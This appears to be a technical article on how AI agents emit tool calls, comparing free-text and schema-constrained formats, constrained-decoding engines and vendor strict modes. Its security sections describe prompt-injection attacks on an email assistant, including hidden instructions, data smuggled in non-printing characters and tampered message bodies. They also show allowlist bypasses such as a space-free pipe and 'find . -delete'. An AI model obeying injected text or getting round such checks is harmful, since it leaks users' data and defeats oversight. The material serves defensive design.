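# Free-text and schema-constrained tool calling: effects on the reliability, monitoring and security of AI agents

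## How a model's output becomes an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where its outputs trigger actions and the results return to it as input. The model produces only text. Ordinary software treats some of that text as instructions and carries out the agent's actions, such as opening a mailbox, running a program or booking a flight.

The text can be prose, a program, or a tool call, which names a function for software to run and gives its arguments. Developers can require a tool call to follow a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values the call may contain. They usually write schemas in JSON Schema, a notation named after JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values inside braces.

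The case for a tight schema as a safety measure rests on three separate claims: that limiting an agent to a few kinds of well-formed request reduces its mistakes, makes it easier for overseers to follow, and makes it harder for an outsider to misuse. Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the others, for reasons that lie in the steps between the model's text and the action.

A hypothetical email assistant has one consequential tool, `send_email(to, subject, body)`. Its user asks it to tell Dana Reyes, a colleague, that Thursday's budget meeting now starts at 3 p.m. The user's contacts also include a client called Dana Cole.

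### The agent loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output $y$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of many small choices:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

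The model generates a tool call token by token, just as it generates any other text. The call comes out well formed only if training and the prompt have made well-formed continuations likely. Once the model has written `"to": "dana.`, for example, the token `reyes` may have a high probability and `cole` a low one, but the probability of `cole` is not zero.

The model gets most of its information about the available tools from text in its prompt, and at this stage a tool's schema is only part of that text. OpenAI inserts the function definitions into the system message (the standing instructions at the head of the prompt), in a syntax on which it trained the model, according to its developer guide *Function calling*. The definitions take up room in the prompt, and developers pay for them as input. Anthropic's service similarly builds a system prompt from each tool's name, plain-language description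 and input schema, according to the company's *Define tools*. OpenAI publishes the format itself for gpt-oss, a series of models whose parameters anyone can download. In that format, each tool appears as a short, code-like type declaration with the descriptions as comments.

The model then generates its output. A discussion thread on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows a raw tool call from gpt-oss. The output begins with a brief note that the task needs a weather function. A header then names `functions.get_weather` as the recipient of the next message, and a marker labels the contents as JSON. The object `{"location":"San Francisco"}` follows, and another marker ends the call.

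A parser turns the model's text into a structured call, with the function's name in one place and its arguments in another. Model families mark their calls differently, so vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the documentation of an open-source program for serving models, lists more than twenty parsers. Some families put JSON between tags, and others write a list of Python-style function calls. The parser for one family has to recognise four styles.

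The validator then checks the parsed call against its schema and any further rules. For `send_email`, it might confirm that all three fields are present and contain text, and that the assistant has not already sent fifty messages in the past hour. A call that matches its schema can still fail to run. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, distinguish interface validity, which is whether a call conforms to the declared contract, from execution validity, which depends on conditions at run time, such as whether a file exists. For example, a call to email a well-formed address has interface validity even if the email cannot be delivered because the recipient's company has closed its mail server.

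A monitor, which can be a rule, a program, another model or a person, may also inspect the call before it runs and can flag or block it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses several kinds. In its manual mode, a person approves the use of certain tools, while in its automatic mode a classifier makes most of those decisions. A built-in set of read-only shell commands runs without an approval prompt.

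The developer's application usually executes the tool call. With Anthropic's *Bash tool*, which gives the model Claude access to a command line, Claude returns the text of a command, and the application runs it and sends back the output. Some tools, such as web search, run on the vendor's servers instead, as Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains. In both cases, the result becomes part of the prompt for the next step. Error messages go back the same way, so an agent that tried a nonexistent command can read "command not found" and try another.

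Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give a compact notation for the loop. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The context $c_t$ is everything so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

For the email assistant, $o_1$ is the user's request, $a_1$ might be a search of the contacts, $o_2$ the addresses found, and $a_2$ the call to `send_email`. The context grows with every round. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's programming agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for one request and exhaust its context window, the limit on input and output tokens together. The growth also affects security, because once the assistant has opened the inbox, text written by strangers is in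 the same sequence of tokens as the user's request.

### The range of action formats

The loosest format is plain prose. The model writes, "I'll let Dana Reyes know that Thursday's budget meeting now starts at 3 p.m.," and software has to extract a recipient, a subject line and a body from the sentence, which contains no subject line. It is also unclear whether the model is giving an instruction to send the message now or proposing to send it once the user approves. A second model could interpret the sentence, but it might also misread it.

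A prompted text format reduces the guessing by agreeing on a layout. ReAct is the historical model for this. Yao and colleagues had a language model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, with three actions for looking things up in Wikipedia: `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a page, `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence containing a given string, and `finish[answer]` ended the task. They did not retrain the model for this. They put a few hand-written examples in the prompt, six for a question-answering task and three for fact-checking, and the model continued the pattern. Adapted to email, an output might read:

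```
Thought: Dana Reyes is the colleague, so I need her work address.
Action: send_email[dana.reyes@example.com | Budget meeting | Thursday's meeting now starts at 3 p.m.]
```

Yao and colleagues describe thoughts as enlarging the action space from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language. A thought has no effect on the outside world, but it stays in the context and influences later steps. The model follows the layout only by imitation. If it drops a bracket or writes a subject line containing a vertical bar, the parser must guess or fail.

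The prose sentence and the ReAct line are both free-text actions, because the model was only told or shown what format to use and a parser must interpret the text it writes. Commercial systems once worked similarly. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes a format in which developers defined the functions in the prompt itself. Anthropic later urged developers to move to a built-in structure that it described as more reliable.

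That built-in structure is the native tool call. The vendor trains the model on a particular call syntax, and the developer receives the name and arguments as separate fields:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "input": {
    "to": "dana.reyes@example.com",
    "subject": "Budget meeting",
    "body": "Thursday's meeting now starts at 3 p.m."
  }
}
```

By default, a schema often doesn't guarantee that a model's tool call will match it. OpenAI calls adherence to the schema "best effort" unless the developer turns on strict mode. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that without enforcement, developers may get invalid JSON, missing fields and inconsistent types even after careful prompting. The prompt template in Anthropic's documentation tells the model that its output will be parsed with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The structured object a developer receives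 can therefore start as free text.

At each step of constrained decoding, software blocks the tokens that would break the schema. The resulting call may look identical to one written without enforcement. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without enforcement, the model might write `"two"` or `"2"` as text, which can break the function that receives it, whereas enforcement ensures the value is a number. Similarly, if the schema lists the permitted recipients of an email, the assistant cannot write `"to": "Dana"` and leave the software to work out which Dana is meant.

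Finally, the model can write a code action, a program or shell command that software then runs:

```python
for person in attendees("Thursday budget meeting"):
    send_email(person, "Budget meeting", "Thursday's meeting now starts at 3 p.m.")
```

The model writes this program as one action, but it may send two messages or two hundred, depending on what `attendees` returns. Programs can repeat steps, branch and pass the result of one tool straight to another. That is much of their appeal, though whether agents perform better with them is a separate question. Some of the models that vLLM supports write their calls in Python notation, such as `[get_weather(city='San Francisco', metric='celsius')]`, but the parser treats this as a list of tool calls, not as a general program to run.

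### Description, enforcement and expressiveness

The term "structured interface" covers three decisions that a developer can make separately: how to describe the tools to the model, whether to enforce the output format, and how much the format can express.

A tool's description is only text that the model reads, and it can be written in prose or in JSON Schema. Sigdel and Baral write one contract for each tool and generate both kinds of description from it, with the same fields, types and limits. Even a detailed schema does not constrain the model's output unless something enforces it. One vLLM setting, for example, forbids tool calls but by default leaves the tool definitions in the prompt. Another forces a call to a named function, and for that setting vLLM's documentation advises developers to put the schema in the prompt as well, so that what the model tends to write agrees with what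 the decoder will force it to write.

Whether a schema is enforced depends on settings that may be separate from it, so one system may enforce a tool definition that another treats only as guidance. When a developer using vLLM requires a call, the software constrains the arguments. When the model is free to choose between a call and ordinary text, vLLM constrains the arguments only if at least one tool has its `strict` field set to true. Otherwise, it extracts calls from raw text. If the developer leaves `strict` unset in OpenAI's Responses API, the service tries to convert the schema into a form it can enforce. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and reports `strict: false` in the response.

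Expressiveness is about which actions the format leaves possible. Here the email example has two versions that matter a good deal. In the open version, `to` is a free-string field, meaning that it accepts arbitrary text:

```json
"to": {"type": "string"}
```

In the closed version, `to` must come from a fixed list of contacts:

```json
"to": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["dana.reyes@example.com", "dana.cole@example.com", "luis.ortega@example.com"]
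}
```

Enforcing the open version ensures only that `to` holds text, which may be any address or not an address at all. Enforcing the closed version limits `to` to three recipients. A developer can restrict the model further by removing the field. OpenAI advises against having a model fill in what the application already knows, so if the order number is known, the refund function should take no arguments and code should supply the number. Similarly, an assistant that only replies to messages could have a `reply(body)` tool, with the application filling in the recipient. A developer can also put the fixed list of contacts in the prompt as a best-effort schema, but without enforcement the model may still produce a fourth address.

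The command line is the hard case for anyone who equates typed calls with control. A call to Anthropic's tool can look like this:

```json
{"command": "ls *.py"}
```

The tool's main field, `command`, holds a string (there is also a switch for restarting the session). Suppose a developer builds a tool with only that string argument and enforces its schema perfectly. Every call will be valid, including `{"command": "rm -rf ~/mail"}`, which deletes a mail folder and everything in it. The schema fixes the format around the string, but the string itself can contain any code in a complete programming language. Each call is in substance a code action inside a typed wrapper, so a format validity of 100 percent is almost no guide to what the agent can do.

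Checking the string afterwards does not reliably catch harmful commands. Anthropic offers sample code that allows nine commands, including `cat`, `grep` and `find`, and rejects operators such as the pipe, which feeds one command's output into another. The company calls this check "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" because it lets through commands such as `cat data.txt|grep x`. Without spaces around the pipe, the code treats `data.txt|grep` as a single word. The command `find . -delete`, which erases everything under the current folder, would also get through because it starts with an approved command and contains no operator. Anthropic recommends relying on isolation instead, which means running the whole session inside a container or virtual machine to limit what a bad command can reach.

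The email tool has a smaller version of the same problem. Even with a closed list of recipients, the `subject` and `body` fields still accept any string, including a password.

### Four measurable properties

"Controllability" is too vague to measure. It helps to divide it into four properties that an experimenter can test one at a time.

**Format validity** is whether a call parses and satisfies its schema. Software can check this automatically, without any information about what the user wanted.

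**Semantic correctness** is whether a valid call is the right action with the right values for the task. Testing it requires a standard for what the right action would have been. Sigdel and Baral use the term "semantic misuse" for calls that satisfy the schema but are unproductive or inappropriate, such as searching for something irrelevant or repeating the same query. According to vLLM's documentation, a forced call is guaranteed to parse but not to be of high quality.

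**Monitorability** is how accurately a monitor can tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones at a given rate of false alarms. The false-alarm rate is essential because a monitor that blocks every email would stop all the unacceptable ones, but also all the acceptable ones.

**Hijack resistance** is how rarely prompt injection makes an agent do what an attacker wants. Prompt injection hides instructions in content that an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. For example, a stranger might send the user of an email assistant a message with white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the latest password-reset email. When the assistant opens the inbox, that text enters its context. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack that slips database commands into what should be plain data. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns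 for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use the term more broadly to include attacks that users type in themselves. They note that users have nothing to gain from attacking an email assistant that acts with their own privileges, so the danger there comes from third parties.

Format validity and semantic correctness can be judged one call at a time. The other two are rates that describe the agent, monitor and attacker together. Hijack resistance also needs to be measured alongside useful work, because an assistant that never sends anything can't be hijacked into sending something.

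A validator can accept a call that does the wrong thing and reject one whose meaning is clear. If the email assistant writes to Dana Cole about the budget meeting, the call satisfies even the closed list of contacts, but it sends an internal matter to a client. If the assistant addresses the right Dana but labels the field `recipient` instead of `to`, the validator rejects the call, even though any person could see what was meant.

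Monitorability can fail even when a call is valid and correct. Suppose the user asks the assistant, which has the open version of the tool, to send a confidential contract to a new lawyer, and the assistant makes the right call. A monitor that sees only the call would need the user's request to distinguish it from theft, since both could send a confidential document to an unfamiliar outside address. An assistant's behavior can also be badly wrong but easy to detect. If it gets stuck in a loop and sends Luis Ortega the same message four hundred times, a simple counter will catch it.

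A closed list of recipients gives some protection against hijacking, because an attacker who is not on the list cannot have mail sent directly to their own address. But the attacker may not need to receive the mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant asked to email the day's schedule to the user's boss. Even if the assistant chooses the tools and the recipient before it reads any untrusted text, an instruction planted in a calendar entry can still change the body of the message. The body could, for instance, ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action, and the request would come from the user's account.

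They also describe an attack that nearly every check would miss. The attacker emails the user, and the user asks the assistant to reply, so the attacker is the correct recipient. Hidden instructions in the email lead the assistant to look up sensitive information and encode it in the reply with non-printing characters, which do not show on a screen. The call satisfies its schema and the visible text answers the email as the user wished, so even a careful person who reads the draft before approving it may see nothing wrong.

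## How constrained decoding enforces a schema

Constrained decoding applies the schema as software picks each token, so the model cannot complete a call with a missing field or a recipient the schema does not list. A validator checks a call only after the model has written it. Constrained decoding leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters only how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities.

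### The masking loop

Before generation starts, the constraining software, called an engine, compiles the schema into a grammar or an automaton. A grammar is a set of rules for building valid strings. An automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string piece by piece, moves between states as it reads, and accepts the string if it finishes in a designated state. Either one defines a language $L$, the set of all complete strings it accepts. For the email tool with the closed list of contacts, $L$ contains every JSON object that has one of the three addresses in `to` and some text in `subject` and `body`.

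Generation then runs as a loop, which Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out in a few lines of pseudocode:

1. The engine advances its parser over the latest token. The parser's state might now record that the output is inside the value of `to`.
2. From that state, the engine computes the token mask, the list of tokens allowed next.
3. The model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary.
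4. The engine sets the logits of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity.
5. Software converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1 and samples a token.

The loop stops when the sampled token is a special one that marks the end of the output. In symbols, let $\ell_t(v)$ be the logit of token $v$ at step $t$, and let $p_t(v)$ be the probability the model would give it without constraints. The mask is

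$$m_t(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some string in } L \text{ begins with } y_1 \ldots y_{t-1} v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the engine samples from

$$q_t(v) = \frac{m_t(v)\, e^{\ell_t(v)}}{\sum_u m_t(u)\, e^{\ell_t(u)}} = \frac{m_t(v)\, p_t(v)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_u m_t(u)\, p_t(u)$$

Because $e^{-\infty} = 0$, a token with a logit of minus infinity has zero probability. $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allows, and dividing by it renormalises the distribution. The mask allows the end token only when the text so far is a complete string in $L$.

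The table traces four moments in the email call. The probabilities are invented, and each row leaves out tokens with negligible probability.

| Text so far | Model's candidates | Allowed by the mask | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"` 0.80, `Sure` 0.15, `{` 0.05 | `{"`, `{` | 0.94, 0.06 |
| `{"` | `to` 0.70, `recipient` 0.30 | `to` | 1 |
| `{"to": "` | `dana` 0.70, `Dana` 0.20, `luis` 0.10 | `dana`, `luis` | 0.875, 0.125 |
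| `{"to": "dana.` | `reyes` 0.90, `cole` 0.06, `smith` 0.04 | `reyes`, `cole` | 0.94, 0.06 |

The mask removes the chatty opening, the wrong field name and the address of a Dana who is not among the contacts. It keeps Dana Cole's address, which is as valid as Dana Reyes's, and slightly raises its probability. Once the output reaches the text of `subject` or `body`, the mask allows nearly the whole vocabulary until the model writes the closing quotation mark, because almost any character may appear inside a string.

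Such constraints work as intended on simple targets. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) generated constraints from web services' published specifications and applied them while models wrote code to call those services. This eliminated illegal addresses, request methods and arguments.

### Nested structures and token boundaries

A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, is enough to enforce the closed list of contacts. One state can represent the point after `dana.`, with one transition for `reyes` and another for `cole`.

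A finite automaton cannot enforce a schema that allows unlimited nesting. Suppose the email tool gains a `quoted` field, which holds an earlier message as an object, and that message can have its own `quoted` field, to any depth. The output must close exactly as many braces as it opened. An automaton with a hundred states cannot distinguish a hundred and one depths, so it treats at least two of them as the same and accepts a wrong number of closing braces. A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack. The parser pushes a return point onto the stack when it enters an inner object, then pops that point when it leaves and resumes the outer object where it left off.

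If the schema limits the nesting depth, a finite automaton is possible in principle, but it needs a separate state for every arrangement of open brackets. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that for $g$ kinds of bracket nested up to depth $d$, the smallest such automaton has $1 + \sum_{k=0}^{d} g^k$ states. With two kinds of bracket and ten levels, that is 2,048 states to track the brackets alone, not counting those needed for field names.

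Flexible field order causes a similar explosion. JSON treats `{"to": ..., "body": ...}` and `{"body": ..., "to": ...}` as the same object, so a faithful engine would accept the fields in any order. It would then have to record which required fields the model has already written, and $k$ such fields have $2^k$ possible subsets. Cao and colleagues show that this growth also occurs with ordinary grammars. Their compiler stores the record outside the compiled states, as a value it updates during generation. Commercial services avoid the problem by fixing the order. OpenAI produces fields in the schema's order, while Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones.

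Another difficulty is that the boundaries of a model's tokens often don't match those of the characters or symbols a grammar describes, such as a brace, a comma or a field name. Cao and colleagues give the example of the token `}}`. In a nested object, its first brace closes the inner object and its second closes the outer one, so the token is valid only if the outer object has all its required fields. The current position in the inner object isn't enough to determine this. The engine has to run the token through the parser one character at a time, using the parser's stack. It must do the same for a token such as `."}`, which ends a sentence, a string and an object.

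The same string can be split into tokens in several ways, which can make the model's predictions less reliable. The model may normally write `reyes` as one token, but `re` followed by `yes` spells the same name and passes the same mask. When the engine inserts some of the text, that text can end partway through a word, at a point where the model would never have split it, and the model's next predictions are then less reliable. Token healing, a technique in the open-source engine Guidance, removes the last token and has the model generate a replacement that begins with the same characters. Geng and colleagues suspect that token healing explains part of Guidance's advantage over other engines.

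### From SQL parsers to agent engines

Cao and colleagues trace the method to PICARD (Torsten Scholak and colleagues, 2021) and Synchromesh (Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, 2022). Both targeted formal languages such as SQL, which is used to query databases. PICARD ran an incremental parser alongside the model and rejected candidate tokens that could not continue a valid query. Synchromesh put the check in a separate "completion engine", which returns the valid continuations of a partial program and can also enforce rules about meaning, such as requiring that a column exist.

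Checking tokens during generation is slow when the vocabulary has a hundred thousand entries or more. Outlines, which Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf described in 2023, does much of this work before generation starts. It converts the schema into a regular expression and then into a finite automaton, and lists the valid tokens for each state. During generation, it looks up the valid tokens instead of searching for them, but the preparation can be slow. On schemas for function calls, Geng and colleagues measured a median compile time of 3.5 seconds for Outlines, against 0.05 seconds or less for two engines that compute their constraints during generation.

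XGrammar, from 2024, uses a pushdown automaton but checks most tokens in advance. The validity of these tokens depends only on the current position in the grammar, so XGrammar can cache the results. It checks the remaining tokens, such as `}}`, during generation because their validity also depends on the stack. This brought masking overhead close to zero for schemas the engine had already compiled.

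Constraints can speed up generation. If the schema allows only `": "` after `{"to`, Guidance inserts those characters without running the model for each token. In Geng and colleagues' measurements on function calls, Guidance took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints.

The assumption that the schema is known well in advance does not hold for agents. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *XGrammar-2* that a request may offer dozens or hundreds of tools, that the set can change between requests, and that the model's own output determines which schema applies. For example, if the model writes the name `send_email`, the arguments must follow that tool's schema, but no schema applies if it writes prose.

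XGrammar-2 uses a construct named TagDispatch to switch between free text and constrained arguments. The developer pairs each tag with a grammar, for example the tag `<function=send_email>` with the grammar for that tool's arguments. The engine first accepts ordinary text while scanning for all the tags with an Aho–Corasick automaton, which finds many strings in a single pass. When the model completes a tag, the engine switches to the matching grammar and masks any token the grammar doesn't allow until the arguments are finished. It then returns to accepting text. A grammar that requires the whole output to be a final answer in JSON would not allow a tool call.

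While the model is writing prose, nothing forces it to call a tool or spell the tag correctly, and a mistyped tag is treated as more prose. Developers can close some of these gaps. For example, XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes a free-text element with a list of excluded strings, which can prevent the prose from containing `<function=`.

XGrammar-2 avoids repeating work when there are many tools. Many schemas share parts, such as a plain string field or a date. The engine computes a fingerprint for each part of a grammar and reuses stored masks wherever the same part appears, even in another request. It also delays computing most masks until the model reaches the state that needs them, since a request with two hundred tools may use only one. While the model is still reading the prompt, the engine prepares a fixed number of the masks that are predicted to take longest. Li and colleagues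 report that XGrammar-2 compiles more than six times faster than earlier engines and adds almost no delay overall.

### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees only that, if generation reaches its end token, the output belongs to the language that the compiled grammar defines. The mask ensures this by allowing the end token only when the output is already a complete string in that language.

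Constrained decoding can still produce invalid JSON if generation stops before the end token. For example, a model can hit its output length limit halfway through the `body` of an email, leaving a string without its closing quotation mark. The result does not parse, even though each token was legal. Anthropic marks such responses with a stop reason and advises developers to retry with a higher limit. Generation can also run on in JSON mode, an older and looser setting that requires valid JSON of any shape. OpenAI warns that the model may produce endless whitespace unless the prompt also asks for JSON. The mask does not prevent this because JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its elements.

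Refusals are an intended exception. If Claude declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal overrides the schema, but Anthropic's service still returns the ordinary status code for success, so software that checks only that code will try to read the refusal as data. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field.

The grammar may also differ from the schema, because engines support only some of JSON Schema's many features. Geng and colleagues call an engine over-constrained when it blocks outputs that the schema permits, and under-constrained when it allows outputs that the schema forbids. They ran four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of feature. The version of XGrammar they tested had compilation errors in only 3 categories but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 and was under-constrained in one. XGrammar's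 pattern is more worrying for an agent that acts on its calls, because a compilation error alerts the developer and an under-constrained grammar does not.

Even when a schema limits a value to a fixed list, Anthropic does not guarantee the value's capitalisation. A schema that permits `Conversation topic 3` may yield `Conversation Topic 3`, with no error. This hardly matters for email addresses, but it could send a file to the wrong folder if two fol
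names differ only in a capital letter.

Finally, some rules can't be expressed in the grammars these engines use. These grammars are context-free, meaning that each grammar rule applies regardless of the text around it. Suppose the email tool has a `confirm_to` field that must repeat the address in `to`. If there are only three contacts, a grammar can list the three matching pairs, but it can't handle arbitrary addresses, because no context-free grammar can require two strings of unlimited length to be identical. A grammar also can't check rules that depend on the outside world, such as that a meeting room must be free. Both kinds of rule need a validator after the decoder, and removing it because the decoder is said to guarantee the schema leaves them unchecked.

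### How many real schemas the engines can enforce

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from function-calling data, public code repositories and the configuration files of working software. They measured each engine's "empirical coverage", counting a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and then produced one valid output. This is a weaker test than checking whether the engine's constraints match the schema exactly, which is impractical because a schema can permit infinitely many outputs. The open-source engines all ran with a small model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and had 40 seconds to compile each schema and another 40 to generate the output.

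| Schemas | No constraints | Guidance | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 79% | 59% | 29% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 28% | 3% | 9% |

For ordinary function calls, the engines add a few points to the score of a model that was already right nine times in ten. The difference is greater on large schemas, where the small model rarely succeeds on its own. Outlines did worse than unconstrained decoding on three of the four sets because its generation often timed out.

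OpenAI's column is not directly comparable with the others because a different model produced the outputs. Its low figures also have a different cause, since the service rejected most of the harder schemas outright. It accepted only 9% of the largest ones, and every output for those was valid. Google's Gemini followed the same pattern, covering 86% of the function-call schemas but only 7% of the GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields. A developer who gets an error message can simplify the schema, so these rejections reduce coverage without reducing safety.

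These numbers date from January 2025, before XGrammar-2 and several extensions to the commercial services, so they are a poor guide to how the engines rank now. The Guidance project, whose engine ranked first, also hosts the benchmark.

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* compares constrained decoding with a simpler method on 9,558 real-world schemas. In the simpler method, the model writes freely, an ordinary validator checks the result, and any error messages go back to the model for another attempt. This method covered 95% of the schemas, typically taking 1 to 3 seconds longer per schema, while some popular constrained decoders covered only 50%. The paper attributes the decoders' shortfall to the limits of context-free grammars, tokens that cross the boundaries between grammar symbols, and growth in the number of states. It also notes that JSON may favor the free-writing method because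 models have seen so much JSON in training.

Validation with feedback suits an agent well because the agent already runs in a loop that returns errors to the model. Validation is also as reliable as masking at keeping invalid calls from running, but it can't guarantee a valid call within a fixed number of attempts. Masking is more attractive when the schema is simple, the model is weak or a second's delay matters. A developer can also use both, with the decoder enforcing what it can and the validator checking the whole schema afterwards.

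### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking guarantees a valid output, but it does not preserve the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, because the mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model was to reach one.

Suppose an email assistant is about to call either `delete_email` or `search_email`, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. `delete_email` requires a numeric message ID, which the assistant has not yet looked up. Without constraints, the model would nearly always put the email's subject line where the ID belongs, so only 1% of its continuations after `delete_email` would be valid, compared with 90% after `search_email`.

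Both beginnings have some valid ending, so the mask changes nothing at this step. The engine picks D 90% of the time. When it does, it then blocks every letter of the subject line, so the model can write only digits. The result is a well-formed request to delete a message whose number the model made up.

Now suppose that software had let the model write freely many times and kept only the valid calls. The share of D among them would be

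$$P(D \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 0.09$$

So the model's own distribution, conditioned on validity, favours the search ten to one, and masking favours the deletion nine to one. The general rule for exact conditioning is

$$P(v \mid y_1 \ldots y_{t-1}, \text{valid}) = \frac{p_t(v)\, \alpha_t(v)}{\sum_u p_t(u)\, \alpha_t(u)}$$

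where $\alpha_t(v)$ is the probability that the model, writing freely after $v$, would end with a valid output. Masking in effect replaces every $\alpha_t(v)$ above zero with 1. Computing the true values would mean adding up the probabilities of an astronomical number of continuations, each of which requires its own run of the model.

The simplest exact correction is rejection sampling, which generates drafts without constraints and discards the invalid ones. In the example, 9.9% of drafts are valid, so each usable call takes about ten drafts on average. If only one draft in a thousand were valid, each usable call would take an average of a thousand drafts.

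Another method generates several drafts with the mask on, then chooses among them by weight. A draft's weight is the product of its $Z_t$ values, where $Z_t$ is the share of probability on the tokens the mask allowed at step $t$. Drafts that begin with D have an average weight of 0.01, and drafts that begin with S have an average weight of 0.9. Weighting restores the right balance if there are enough drafts of both kinds. With five drafts, there is a 59% chance that all of them begin with D, in which case weighting can't help. With twenty drafts, the chance falls to 12%, but generating them takes twenty times the computation of a single draft.

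Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses earlier drafts to improve later ones. Cao and colleagues describe it as adaptive sampling that corrects the distortion of token-level masking. The first draft uses ordinary masking, as though every $\alpha$ were 1. The algorithm records how much probability the mask removes and lowers its estimates of $\alpha$ for the beginnings that led to those removals. In the email example, if the mask removes the whole 99% at the first character of the ID, a single draft that starts with D reduces D's share from 90% to about 8%. When the mask removes probability across many later branches, the estimates improve much more slowly. They also hold only for one prompt, and an agent's prompt changes at every step, so the agent would have to generate the extra drafts again for each action.

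Diffusion language models permit a faster calculation. They fill in many positions at once and revise them over several rounds, predicting each position independently within a round. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, use that independence to sample exactly from a round's predictions, conditioned on validity. The method added less than 5% to the running time on a function-calling test. It works for constraints that a finite automaton can express, and it is exact only for each round. Conditioning the whole process on validity remains intractable, even for these models.

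The distortion matters more when the mask has to intervene often. If a model has learned the call format well, nearly all its continuations are valid, every $\alpha$ is close to 1, and masking and conditioning nearly agree. This is one reason to show the model the schema as well as enforcing it, as vLLM's documentation recommends. Problems arise when the schema doesn't allow what the model would otherwise express, such as "I don't have the message ID". OpenAI cautions that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, which can lead to invented values, and suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case. OpenAI also warns that output constrained by a custom grammar can become very long or repetitive, with valid syntax but the wrong meaning.

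### Strict modes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* presents strict schemas as the successor to JSON mode. When a developer sets `strict: true` on a function, the arguments of each call match its schema. The schema must mark every field as required and forbid any others, so an optional field must be written as a required one that may be null. A schema may have up to 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values. Strict-mode requests with unsupported schemas return an error.

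Within that subset, OpenAI enforces numeric ranges, text patterns, the number of items in a list, and formats such as dates and email addresses. It can also enforce a grammar that the developer writes, for tools whose input is not JSON. The Responses API enforces schemas by default, but the older Chat Completions API does so only if the developer asks. If a fine-tuned model, meaning one that a customer has trained further, makes several calls in one turn, OpenAI turns strict mode off for those calls.

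Anthropic's setting has the same name and covers both the tool's name and its arguments. It allows optional fields but limits them to 24 across all the strict schemas in a request, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar. A request may contain up to 20 strict tools, and compilation stops after 180 seconds. The supported subset is narrower than OpenAI's in some respects. It excludes numeric ranges, limits on string length, and recursive schemas, such as one for an email that can quote another email.

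Developers can easily misread how Anthropic's client libraries handle numeric ranges, which the decoder does not support. If a developer specifies a minimum of 100 for an integer, most of the libraries' helpers remove the limit from the schema and add it to the field's description as a hint to the model. The decoder then enforces only that the value is an integer, though in some cases the helpers check the finished response against the original schema. Anthropic does not accept the strict setting for tools that operate a computer's screen or a web browser.

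Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* defines several function-calling modes. In Auto mode, the default, the model chooses between a function call and prose. In Any mode, it can produce only function calls, and the developer can limit it to a list of named functions. None mode rules out calls, and Validated mode constrains the output to either a call or prose. These definitions cover the kind of output and the choice of function, but they don't specify which JSON schema features the decoder enforces inside the arguments, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish long lists of them.

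| | What the setting enforces | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, `strict: true` | Arguments match the schema, including numeric ranges and patterns | Every field must be required; off for several calls in one turn by a fine-tuned model |
| Anthropic, `strict: true` | Tool name and arguments match the schema | No numeric ranges or recursion; capitals in listed values may differ; 20 strict tools per request |
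| Google Cloud, Any mode | Output is a call to one of the permitted functions | Mode definition does not list enforced schema features |

Other vendors offer similar guarantees, also with limits. Cohere's *How do Structured Outputs Work?* describes an experimental setting that prevents the model from inventing tool names or parameters and from using the wrong data types. The setting supports up to 200 fields across all tools.

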